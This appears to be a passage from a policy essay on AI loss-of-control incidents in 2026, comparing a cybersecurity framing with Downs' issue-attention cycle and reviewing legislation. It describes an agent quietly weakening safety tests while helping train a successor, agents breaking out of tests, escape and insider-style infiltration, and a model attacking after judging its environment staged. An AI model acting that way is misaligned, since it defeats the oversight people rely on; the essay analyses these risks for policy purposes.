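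Containing an agent means keeping it within limits, for example by cutting off its internet access. Controlling it means making sure it does what people want, including where it has permission to act. Suppose a company lets an agent help train its next model. The agent could quietly weaken the safety tests without breaking into anything, so there would be no intruder to detect and no outside victim to raise the alarm.

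Sourbut similarly distinguishes what AI agents have already done, which is break into systems and break out of tests, from two other kinds of rogue activity that remain hypothetical. One is a full escape, and the other is infiltration, in which an AI system acts as a hostile insider. The cyber template fits break-ins best. It also includes some defences against human insiders that should work against AI systems, such as keeping logs and limiting what each employee can access, but background checks and the threat of prison will not work.

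In one of Anthropic's incidents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model recognised that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Containing the model by cutting off its internet access would have prevented the harm, but would not have addressed the cause, which was the model's willingness to act on a convenient guess.

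The July attack provided a small example of how protection against a familiar threat, human hackers, can make a novel one harder to handle. Hugging Face reported that safeguards on the leading commercial models, which are largely meant to stop people from misusing them, hampered its own defenders. Covino and his co-authors therefore want the government to help trusted defenders get access to stronger tools.

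Still, the cyber frame suits the incidents that have happened so far. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions in all of them: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. Ordinary security work can address all three. The frame will become a problem if officials do nothing beyond that work, which Weber's single action bias gives some reason to fear. It also offers almost no help against gradual loss of control.

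### Will the attention last?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. At first only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. Next they realise how much a solution would cost. Interest then declines as they get discouraged or bored, and finally the problem gets only occasional attention for a long time.

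Loss of control spent years in the first stage and entered the second in July. The argument over Amodei's proposals may be an early sign of the third, since a slowdown would cost companies money and might help foreign rivals. *AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) shows that on 6 August Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that in September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House committees that received it in July.

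Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it didn't stay exciting for long. Loss of control meets the first two conditions. It has been exciting so far, and further incidents could keep it that way, as they did for cyber. But frequent small escapes could become routine, as data breaches have, and people might then pay less attention to each.

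Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes created during a period of alarm usually survive it. Four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, whether governments create such bodies matters more than the number of headlines. Anthrax has stayed on the agenda since 2001 because staff, contracts and a budget line are devoted to it. On loss of control, Britain has so far promised to explore changes to a bill, and Executive Order 14409, the main American measure of the year, still doesn't mention the risk.
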